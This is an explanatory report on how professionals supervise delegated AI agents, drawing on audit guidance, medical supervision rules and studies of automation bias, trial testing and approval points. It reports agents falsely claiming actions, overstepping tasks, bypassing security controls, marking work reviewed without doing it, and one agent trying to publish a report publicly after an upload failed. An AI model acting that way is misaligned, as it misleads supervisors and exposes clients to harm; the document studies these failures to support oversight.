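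Five accountancy bodies in the UK and Ireland have gone further on agents. In June, their joint committee, the CCAB, issued its *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) for consultation. The draft would have accountants keep agents within "constrained autonomy" that the accountants define. They remain responsible for the outcome, and should have safeguards, possibly including a kill switch, and monitoring that lets them intervene when an agent exceeds its limits. They should also be able to explain any material limitations of the tool to a client.

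The draft identifies a risk specific to auditors, who must not make management's decisions at a company they audit. If an auditor's agent finds a misclassified expense and corrects it in the client's ledger, the auditor may have made a management decision and will then be auditing her own correction. Even an accurate correction could compromise her independence, so a reviewer who checked only the accuracy of the agent's work would miss the problem.

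The CCAB is less helpful on how much to check. Its practical tips include always verifying AI-generated data against authoritative sources. For an agent that reads thousands of invoices, that would mean redoing most of the work. The committee had several AI tools draft the statement and then revised a composite of the drafts, partly to get accountants talking about the subject.

### The first audit guidance on agents

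In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the central technical teams that build or approve tools inside audit firms. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) described it as the first guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits from any audit regulator in the world. In a large firm, then, a central team tests an agent and trains the person who supervises it on a particular audit in what she needs to know, so she does not have to investigate it from scratch, but a sole practitioner has no such team.

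The FRC groups the safeguards into design, certification, staff education and human review, and treats them as partial substitutes for one another. If a tool performs consistently well in testing and the firm has trained its staff properly, staff may review its output less extensively. If staff write their own instructions for the tool, central testing is a less reliable guide to how it will behave, so more review may be appropriate.

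For the FRC, certification means confirming that a tool works as intended in a particular use. Certifying an agent to summarise board minutes does not certify it to read leases. Audit firms usually cannot inspect a language model's training data and may be unable to examine the internal logic of bought-in components, so testing the output matters more than it would for ordinary software. The FRC suggests testing expected uses, unusual cases, varied material and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Reasons to recertify a tool include an update that materially changes its performance, a new use, observed problems or the passage of time.

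Reviewers need enough competence to identify likely defects in the output. Knowledge of accounting and auditing may be enough for some uses, while others need a specialist. Reviewers should also know what the tool is for, where it performs badly and how automation bias could affect them.

Supervisors can make mistakes even when a tool's output is correct. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool is designed to check contracts for leases and summarise only the relevant sections. It does this correctly, but an auditor thinks it has summarised the whole contracts, so she never looks for other obligations that might belong in the accounts.

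Two examples in the guidance show how differently firms might divide work between auditor and tool. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the imaginary firm still requires the auditor to read them herself. The summary helps her focus and might include something she would otherwise miss, but it doesn't save her much reading. The firm considered a more complex tool that might need less review, but decided that current models were too uncertain.

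In the other example, a partly agentic tool scores sales contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. Auditors then test the contracts that score above a threshold, but nobody checks each score. The model refers a contract to a person when its certainty is too low, and the certification team tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts. This approach saves far more labour, but if the model confidently misreads a risky contract and gives it a low score, the contract never reaches an auditor. The firm trains auditors to watch for signs of this problem in the contracts they do test, which should help if the tool repeats a mistake but not if the mistake is isolated. Whether the approach is sound depends mostly on the central team's testing, which auditors in the field have little means of judging.

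### How physicians supervise other clinicians

In medicine, the people who take on delegated work usually have credentials of their own. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients. Physician assistants (called physician associates in some places) train in general medicine and traditionally work under a physician. Where the law requires supervision, the main methods are co-signatures, chart review and limits on what these clinicians may do.

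When a physician must co-sign an order before anyone carries it out, her signature works like an approval point. A co-signature on the notes the next morning documents her responsibility but cannot prevent the previous day's mistakes. In a chart review, the physician reads a sample of records after treatment. Limits on scope bar the supervised clinician from some decisions, such as prescribing certain drugs.

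Supervision requirements for clinicians who are not physicians vary widely. More than half of American states let nurse practitioners practise without a physician's supervision, some only after a period of supervised work. Texas requires a written agreement through which a physician delegates the authority to prescribe. Missouri has required collaborating physicians to review at least a tenth of a nurse practitioner's charts every two weeks, and a fifth of the charts that include controlled substance prescriptions. In England, nurses with a prescribing qualification can prescribe independently, but physician associates cannot prescribe at all. These differences over similar work suggest that lawmakers did not base the rules on an agreed measure of how much supervision is enough.

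Sampling a tenth of the charts is a poor way to catch individual errors. If a nurse practitioner sees 200 patients in two weeks and makes a serious mistake with four of them, a random review of 20 charts has only about a 35 per cent chance of including at least one of those mistakes. Sampling is much better at revealing habits, such as prescribing an antibiotic for every cough. Physicians can accept the missed errors partly because the nurse has passed examinations, holds a licence she could lose and can call when a case worries her.

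### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its intended patients, its required inputs, how its logic works, and the data and studies behind it. Clinicians should also be told anything relevant about the individual patient, such as a missing test result. The FDA has reasoned that a clinician in an emergency is unlikely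 to have time for an independent review, however good the explanation.

The FDA's condition resembles ISA 620's review of assumptions, methods and data, but it applies to a product's design. ISA 620 requires the auditor to evaluate the work, but a program can meet the FDA's condition by making review possible, even if the physician never opens the explanation. The condition also presupposes that a clinician decides what to do. If an agent acts by itself, nobody reviews the basis of its recommendation before it takes effect.

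In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The patient answers questions about her health, and the system decides whether to renew. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier types of drug, including those for pain and attention deficit disorder. Under the plan as announced, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class without prior review.

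The threshold resembles a period of supervised practice for a new clinician. Counting each drug class separately is sensible, because a system that makes good decisions about blood pressure drugs may still make bad ones about antidepressants. But 250 cases cannot rule out rare errors. A system that made a dangerous mistake on average once in 500 renewals would have roughly a 60 per cent chance of passing the review without making one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the mistake affects the patient and how often physicians make it themselves.

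### Applying ISA 620 to a lease agent

Suppose an auditor is examining a retailer that rents 200 shops. International accounting standards require the retailer to record a liability for its future rents, discounted to their present value. The auditor has an agent read all the leases, decide how long each is likely to last, choose discount rates and calculate a total that she can compare with the retailer's figure. The steps in ISA 620 provide a useful check, although the standard does not strictly apply, because the agent is neither a person nor an organisation and lease accounting is part of the auditor's own field.

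Knowledge of the field is as useful for supervising an AI agent as it is for supervising people. For example, a retailer might lease a shop for £100,000 a year, payable at the end of each year for five years, with an option to stay for five more. The lease liability includes the extra years only if the retailer is reasonably certain to use the option. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the liability is about £433,000 without the extension and £772,000 with it. Raising the rate to 6 per cent reduces the larger figure only slightly, to £736,000. An auditor who knows this will spend her time on how the agent handles extension options, and will ask whether it considers evidence outside the lease, such as an expensive refit that would make the retailer want to stay.

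The procedure's usual way of evaluating competence does not work for an agent. A human valuer has a licence, a record of similar work and a reputation that a bad valuation could ruin, but the agent has no licence and no reputation of its own to lose. Its vendor does have a reputation, and ISA 620 allows an auditor to consider an organisation's quality controls as well as an individual's skills. Inquiries about the vendor are therefore worthwhile, but they cannot show that the agent reads this retailer's leases correctly. An agent's weaknesses also may not follow professional specialties the way an actuary's do. For example, it might handle complicated rent reviews well but miss a one-line amendment in a scanned letter.

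The auditor can test the agent instead of relying on credentials. She might value 30 of the leases by hand, including some with amendments and unclear options, and compare her answers with the agent's. If she had chosen the leases at random and the agent got all 30 right, she could be 95 per cent confident that it got fewer than about one lease in ten wrong. That would not justify relying on the agent's total alone, but it might be enough alongside other evidence. If she chose difficult leases on purpose, she would learn more about where the agent fails but less about how often it does.

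To assess an agent's objectivity, the auditor needs to ask whether the retailer used the same product to prepare its own figure. The agent owns no shares in the retailer, so the usual questions about financial interests would not reveal this problem. If both copies of the product overlook the same kind of amendment, the two totals will agree and both will be wrong. ISA 620 treats a person's significant role in preparing the figures under audit as a threat to objectivity that safeguards may be unable to remove. Using the same model on both sides creates a similar threat.

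The practice of agreeing the scope of work carries over only partly to agents. The auditor can write down which leases to include, which accounting standard to follow and when to refer a question to her. A valuer given these instructions might object that they leave out the warehouses, but an agent may proceed without comment. The FRC also warns that an agent's version of its goal can drift as the system compresses the original instructions to save space, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. So the auditor should compare the finished work with her original instructions. An agent cannot give a binding promise of confidentiality, so she has to rely on the vendor's contract and the agent's access settings.

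The review of assumptions, methods and data is the part that applies best to supervising an agent. The auditor can recalculate several liabilities, compare the discount rates with the retailer's borrowing costs, and check the lease terms against the signed contracts. She also has to check that the set of leases is complete. An agent can value 196 leases correctly and still understate the total because nobody uploaded the other four, so she should compare its list with the rent payments from the retailer's bank account. If she finds an error, she can have the agent redo the work, but she should check whether the same mistake affects other leases and whether the new run changed any correct answers.

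ISA 620 allows an auditor to consider her experience with an expert's earlier work, and a valuer who was careful in October will probably still be careful in January. But the vendor may have replaced an AI agent's model in that time. Before using the agent again at the year end, the auditor should find out whether anything has changed and, if so, run the same 30 leases through it and check whether any results differ.

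## Learning what the agent can do and where it fails

The auditor's test of 30 leases would show roughly how often her agent makes mistakes. A supervisor needs several other facts before she delegates, each of which affects a decision. Suppose a family doctor's practice buys an agent to handle the 60 or so test results it receives every working day. The agent reads each result, looks up the patient's record, drafts a letter to the patient, books follow-up appointments and prepares referrals to specialists.

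### Facts to learn before delegating

The doctor needs to know what the agent may do alone, so she can decide which steps to keep for herself. "Handles results" could mean that it drafts letters for her to send or that it sends them itself. She should also ask what triggers it. If a new result is enough to trigger it, the agent may write to a patient at two in the morning.

She should connect only the accounts the agent needs for its work. An agent that reads results and drafts letters doesn't need the prescribing system, and if it can't open that system, it can't cancel a prescription by mistake.

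Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a letter that wrongly tells a patient he has cancer, so the supervisor has to check them beforehand. Other actions can be undone only for a while. A referral to the wrong clinic does little harm if she notices it the same day, but much more if the patient has already waited six weeks for the appointment.

Knowing how the agent fails lets a doctor decide what to look for. Suppose the agent compares each test result with the normal range but tends to ignore the patient's earlier results. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, can rise by two-thirds within days and still be in the normal range, even though such a rise may mean that the kidneys are injured. A doctor who knows about this weakness will look at the trend herself.

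She should also find out what the agent tends to miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

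The agent's error rate on tasks like hers determines how much she must check and whether the agent is worth having. With 300 results a week, a 1 per cent error rate means three mistakes and a 10 per cent rate means 30. She is unlikely to learn the rate just by using the agent. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

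She also has to know what an update changes, because that determines when she can no longer rely on her earlier experience. She can ask the vendor whether it announces updates, whether she can postpone one, and where the product displays its version.

Researchers call a person's working idea of how a system behaves a "mental model", and there is some evidence that an accurate one helps. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which human-AI teams performed better when the people accurately understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate than before.

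### Technical facts she can leave out

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, studied which facts about an agent people use. Sixty university volunteers played a surveillance game in which each flew one aircraft and an agent flew another. One group read a six-page description of the agent, another practised with it for a round, and a control group learned only how to command it. In interviews afterwards, 23 participants said they valued knowing how the agent chose its route and targets, because they could then anticipate what it would do. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, particularly that its aircraft was less vulnerable to enemy weapons than their own. Most participants considered the two formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during the game. Finer technical details helped people with a background in AI.

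That agent followed fixed rules, and nearly all the participants were keen video game players, so the findings apply only loosely to a doctor and a language model. But they suggest that a supervisor can ignore a technical fact if knowing it could not change what she delegates, what she checks or when she tests the agent again. By this standard, she does not need to know the model's size, the design of its neural network or the mathematics of its training.

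Most benchmark scores are little help in predicting how often an agent will fail at a particular job. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what an accuracy of 85 per cent on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, would mean to an everyday user. A doctor could not work out from that score how often an agent misreads her laboratory's reports. The paper also points out that people can make errors when they generalise from what they have seen an AI do. A doctor who watches the agent summarise a difficult cardiology letter may assume that she can trust it with something easier, such as matching a result to the right patient, but what is easier for a person may not be easier for an agent.

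A supervisor should know that an agent can lose an instruction during a long task, as Summer Yue's did, and that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. If the doctor asks the agent why it called a result normal, a convincing reply is weak evidence that it looked at the earlier results.

### How delegated work goes wrong

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for delegation failures, in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out the work. They used a language model to help identify 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, then sorted the 6,623 failures in them into 23 categories and seven groups.

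Most of the posts were about programming, so the examples in the table are illustrations from the doctor's practice.

| Group | Share of reported failures | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, uses far more time or money than the task warrants, or stops too early | It processes 45 of the day's 60 results and hands the batch back |
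| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction, departs from the agreed plan, makes an unsuitable plan, or fails to adapt when circumstances change | Told to compare each result with the patient's last one, it uses only the normal range |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Gives a false account of its actions, its tools, its files or its sources | It reports messaging a patient but never sent the message |
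| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Exceeds its task or role, takes a serious step without asking, bypasses a security control, gives other agents too much authority, or asks permission needlessly | Asked to draft a letter, it also cancels a prescription |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Sounds too certain, gives way to the user against the evidence, flatters, or overrates its own work | The doctor blames a patient's anaemia on diet, and it agrees despite signs of bleeding in the record |
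| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses information to people or systems that should not have it | It puts one patient's result in another patient's letter |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Achieves apparent success without meeting the real goal | Told to leave no result unreviewed by evening, it marks them all as reviewed |

The percentages reflect what people complain about on Reddit, which is a poor guide to what happens most often. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the categories. The share of users who had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. Of the 17 people who considered agents that agree with the user against the evidence, 15 had encountered one, yet this category made up only 1.4 per cent of the Reddit reports. Only one person in 14 had experienced an information leak,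 but people may not find out about leaks.

The users generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. They rated bypassing security controls as the most severe, at about 4.2 out of 5. These were opinions, and nobody measured which failures the users would actually miss, but the pattern is plausible. The doctor can see flattery on her screen, but she will discover that a message wasn't sent only if she checks the agent's report against the outbox.

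The users were bad at listing an agent's faults from memory. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure they had experienced, and their answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories. Thirteen of the 16 people who considered excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A supervisor who records failures as they happen will probably know her agent much better than one who relies on a general impression.

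Mittal and colleagues were interested in an agent's conduct, so their taxonomy excludes cases in which the agent wasn't good enough at the task. This is an important gap for professionals. If an agent follows every instruction and reports its actions truthfully but misreads the signs of a rare blood disorder, its mistake would not appear in the table. The doctor has to add such mistakes from her knowledge of medicine.

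### Is general AI training enough?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial of 44 physicians registered in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. A hospital or law firm might hope that a general course like this would prepare its staff to supervise any agent.

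In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 44 participants to two groups of 22 and gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Everyone could consult conventional references and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a model released in 2024. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups graded the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

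The physicians with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Consulting ChatGPT was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted it, so some participants may never have seen the errors.

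The course evidently did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, though without it they might have lost more than 14 points. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

The comparison is also weak because one group had good advice on all six cases and the other on only three. Even a physician who saw through every planted error would have had to solve the other three cases without useful help from the AI. Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but this loss of help may explain some of the gap.

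That help can make a large difference. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial in Pakistan, found that trained physicians scored 71.4 per cent with access to a language model and 42.6 per cent without it. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews and which did not test training, access to GPT-4 hardly changed physicians' median scores (76 per cent with it, 74 per cent without). The two trials do not show that training explains the difference in their results, because the physicians without AI scored very differently in the two trials and the Pakistani trial had no untrained group either.

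The studies that compare trained and untrained people come mostly from schools. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1 per cent of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary, the text also led students to reject more of the correct recommendations. A supervisor who responded the same way would reject more of an agent's correct work without catching more of its errors.

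Telling people to be suspicious of an AI may not help them spot its bad advice. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which participants classified images with advice from an AI that grew steadily less reliable. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Practice looks more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, evaluating the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot. When they used a prompt that left out important information, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, against 27.9 per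 cent for pupils who did not attend. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher. The researchers had to assign whole classes to the workshop instead of individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Clerc and colleagues found that the pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI did not reliably predict their behaviour. Adults who know more about AI may even be more overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which the more AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their own performance more. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot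 made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups felt more influenced by it than the remaining students did, so feeling influenced did not help them tell good advice from bad.

General training alone therefore seems insufficient, though none of these studies involved professionals supervising agents. A course that includes practice with the agent they will supervise would probably help professionals more than a longer lecture.

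### How far professional experience protects

Knowledge of the subject may give better protection. Among the programmers, skill was associated with catching hidden errors, while experience with agents was not. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, suggests that this protection is incomplete. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside simulated suggestions presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

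Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The results therefore show that bad advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in practice.

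*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) found a stronger effect of experience. In the study, 20 trainee radiologists received 15 invented breast-imaging cases with AI estimates of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage trainees' share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3 to 45.3 per cent, while advanced trainees' share barely changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent.

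One possible reason is that these cases were written reports, so a well-trained reader could check the AI's estimate against the stated findings, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret an image. There were only ten advanced trainees, so the result could also be partly due to chance.

### Running a trial period

A supervisor can learn about her own agent by giving it real work before anyone depends on the results. In the surveillance game, participants who had read about the agent settled on sophisticated strategies fastest, but they became too cautious to score highly. Those who had practised with it experimented more but understood less about how it worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free exploration.

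The doctor might choose 30 of last month's results at random and have the agent process them with its ability to send or book anything switched off. She should decide beforehand what counts as an error, and record her own decision on each result before looking at the agent's so that it does not sway her. Even when the letter is right, she should check for actions she did not want.

Suppose she finds no errors. If the agent gets a fraction *p* of tasks wrong, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule gives the auditor's limit of nearly 10 per cent after 30 clean leases, and the 300 clean summaries a lawyer would need for a limit of 1 per cent. At this practice, the limit would still allow almost 30 mistakes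 a week after 30 clean results, and about nine after 100.

If she finds one error in 30 tasks, her best estimate of the error rate is 3.3 per cent, but the upper limit rises to about 15 per cent. The calculation also assumes that she notices every error. If she catches only 75 per cent of errors and finds none in 30 tasks, the error rate could still be as high as nearly 13 per cent.

The tasks have to be independent, meaning that success on one does not make success on another more likely. Thirty cholesterol results in the same format are closer to one test than to thirty, because an agent that reads the format correctly once will probably do so every time.

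The results a supervisor checks also have to be representative of the work to come. The readers in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions in a row because the researchers arranged the order. If errors had occurred at random at the later rate of 12 in 40, the chance of ten correct suggestions in a row would have been only about 3 per cent. A supervisor can mislead herself in the same way by starting the agent on simple cases. Even a random sample of 30 results may include no cancers, so the doctor should test some cancer cases separately and keep them out of the calculation.

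This practice handles 300 results a week, so the doctor could run the larger trial by processing one week's results herself alongside the agent. A tax adviser who prepares 40 complicated returns a year has too few for a trial of that size. Even if the agent got all 40 right, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 7 per cent, and she would still have good reason to check every return.

### Updates and new kinds of task

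An update can replace an agent that passed the trial with one that nobody at the practice has tested. The new version may well be better on average but make new kinds of errors. Say the old version overlooked trends but always read units correctly, while the new one notices trends but sometimes confuses two units for blood sugar. The doctor has learned to check the trends and skip the units, so she will miss the unit errors. Bansal and colleagues called this problem the "performance/compatibility tradeoff" in the title of another 2019 paper.

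Mittal and colleagues found that adherence failures fell from about 31 to 21 per cent of the failures users reported between January 2025 and June 2026, while termination and resource failures became more common. They suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger tasks. A supervisor who learned about agents in early 2025 might now overlook the failures that have since become more common.

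Repeating the old trial tasks after an update, as the auditor would with her leases, shows changes only on those tasks. Even if 30 results are unchanged, the update could still have broken nearly one task in ten. A new random sample of tasks is better evidence, particularly if the doctor has already used the old ones to adjust her instructions.

The trial result becomes weaker evidence when the agent is given a new kind of task, even if the agent stays the same. If it handled three hundred blood results without error, the doctor still knows little about how well it reads scanned hospital letters, because the blood results are no longer representative of its work. The laboratory could cause a similar problem by redesigning its reports. In either case, the doctor should go back to checking every affected item until she has run a new trial.

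## Setting limits and choosing which actions need approval

After a trial, a supervisor knows roughly how often her agent makes mistakes and what kind they are, so she can write instructions that limit the damage. As Mittal and colleagues point out, people usually delegate in loose, high-level language, which leaves the agent to decide how to do the work. A law firm's receptionist who is told to "deal with new enquiries" knows not to promise anyone that the firm will take the case, but an agent may not know this.

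### Writing the instructions

Good instructions state the goal, what counts as done, which sources the agent may use, what it must never do, and when it must stop and ask. Suppose a small firm that represents employees wants an agent to process enquiries from its website. The firm's lawyer might write:

- Goal: prepare each enquiry so that a lawyer can decide within one working day whether to take the case.
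- Done: the enquiry has a folder with the person's name, the employer's name, a summary of the dispute, the date of any dismissal and the results of a conflict search (a check that the firm doesn't already act for the other side).
- Sources: the enquiry itself and the firm's client list, but no other client's documents.
- Never: send anything outside the firm except the standard acknowledgement, comment on a person's chances, or delete an enquiry.
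- Stop and ask: when either name matches a client, when a legal deadline may be less than two weeks away, or when it is unclear what the person wants.

Anyone at the firm can open a folder and see whether the agent has finished. They couldn't check this if the instruction were "Gather the relevant information", because the agent would also decide what was relevant. Vague wording is riskier still when the agent can act on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have been a colleague's. Similarly, if a bookkeeper has two suppliers called Harris and writes "cancel the Harris payment", the agent could cancel the wrong one.

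Writing such instructions mostly takes knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what counted as done, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work. Users who seemed to be novices at the task achieved verifiable success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate expertise. By this measure, an accountant who has never programmed in Python is an expert if she can state exactly which rules a reconciliation must follow. But a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users who simply wrote clearly may have scored well on both.

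A written ban is weak protection by itself, as Summer Yue found, so the law firm should also remove the agent's permission to delete enquiries. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some software developers already set limits of this kind, configuring an agent's autonomy and barring it from certain code libraries before they hand over a task.

Banning one method may leave others open. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) discusses what it means to deny permission when an agent can find another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site before an automatic check blocked it. A lawyer who bans only "emailing client documents" could find that her agent has shared them through a public link. She would be safer banning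 the outcome (client information leaving the firm) and removing every permission that would allow it.

### Placing approval points

A supervisor can decide which actions need approval by asking whether anyone can undo each one and whether it affects people outside the office. An agent can name a folder without asking her, but she should see an email to a client before the agent sends it.

Some actions are hard to undo or affect people outside the office, but not both. Permanently deleting a file may affect only the office, but nobody can restore it, so the agent should move files to an archive instead. An appointment involves a patient, but a receptionist can usually move it, so checking the bookings once a day may be enough.

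*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent ask for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its ordinary scope. Low-risk steps might need only a log and a later check. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Access settings work better for private information than approval points do. The two questions are a poor test for it because opening a medical record changes nothing and affects nobody at that moment, but the agent may repeat what it read in a later message.

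Only a small share of actions may need approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own model classified nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, though. The irreversible share is probably higher at a clinic, where much of the work ends in a message or a prescription.

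The table applies the two questions to three agents.

| Agent | Action | Can anyone undo it? | Does it affect outsiders? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm intake | Open a folder and run a conflict search | Yes | No | Runs alone |
| Law firm intake | Send the standard acknowledgement | No | Yes | Lawyer approves the wording once |
| Law firm intake | Send an engagement letter or turn someone away | No | Yes | Lawyer approves each one |
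| Clinic refills | Look up test results and draft a renewal | Yes | No | Runs alone |
| Clinic refills | Send a renewal to the pharmacy | Only until the patient collects the drug | Yes | Prescriber approves each one |
| Clinic refills | Refuse a refill | Only if someone notices in time | Yes | Prescriber approves each one |
| Bookkeeping | Assign an expense to a category | Yes, until the accounts are final | No | Runs alone, with a weekly review |
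| Bookkeeping | Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Yes, from the next payment | Bookkeeper approves after phoning the supplier |
| Bookkeeping | Pay a supplier | Rarely | Yes | Bookkeeper approves each payment |

*From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026), from the legal software company Filevine, sorts a law firm's tasks into green, yellow and red. Agents can run freely on green tasks, which include intake routing, but a person would have to approve every email to a client, an opposing lawyer or a court. Letting an intake agent run freely seems about right for opening folders, but the agent can also do harm by failing to act. If it mistakes a fired worker's message for advertising, it will not ask for approval, and the worker's deadline may pass. An approval point catches only what the agent proposes to do, so the lawyer also needs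 a daily list of the enquiries the agent set aside.

Refusing a renewal could cause a seizure if it leaves a patient without epilepsy medicine. The clinic could easily require approval for renewals but forget about refusals, because refusing looks like the cautious choice.

A supervisor should also consider what happens automatically after an action. When the bookkeeping agent changes a supplier's bank details, it makes an internal edit that takes seconds to reverse. But if a fraudulent email prompted the change and no one reverses it before Friday's payment run, the money goes to the fraudster. The bookkeeper also needs a daily spending limit. If she lets the agent pay any bill under £200 without asking, it could make fifty payments of £190, for a total of £9,500.

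### Reviewing the agent's plan

Some agents write a step-by-step plan that the supervisor can edit before work starts. For example, a bookkeeper who asks an agent to close the month's accounts might see that the plan includes writing off every unmatched transaction under £50, and delete that step.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works. In the study, 248 people recruited online supervised an agent on six simulated tasks, such as buying currency, booking a flight and planning a trip. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed.

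Editing clearly improved the plan for only one task. In that task, the agent had put two currency transactions into a single step, so it carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it did. Editing lowered the average quality of the three sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Over all six tasks, it did not significantly change how often the agent succeeded.

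Editing the plans also did not make participants' trust better placed. He and colleagues counted trust as well placed when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, and this happened about half the time with or without editing. Among participants who could not edit, only 3 to 21 per cent distrusted any given flawed plan. One participant who found the planning hard "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Participants who were involved in planning found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

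Checking individual actions helped more consistently, though not on every task. When planning a trip, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6 per cent of the time when nobody could intervene and 23 per cent when participants could correct its actions.

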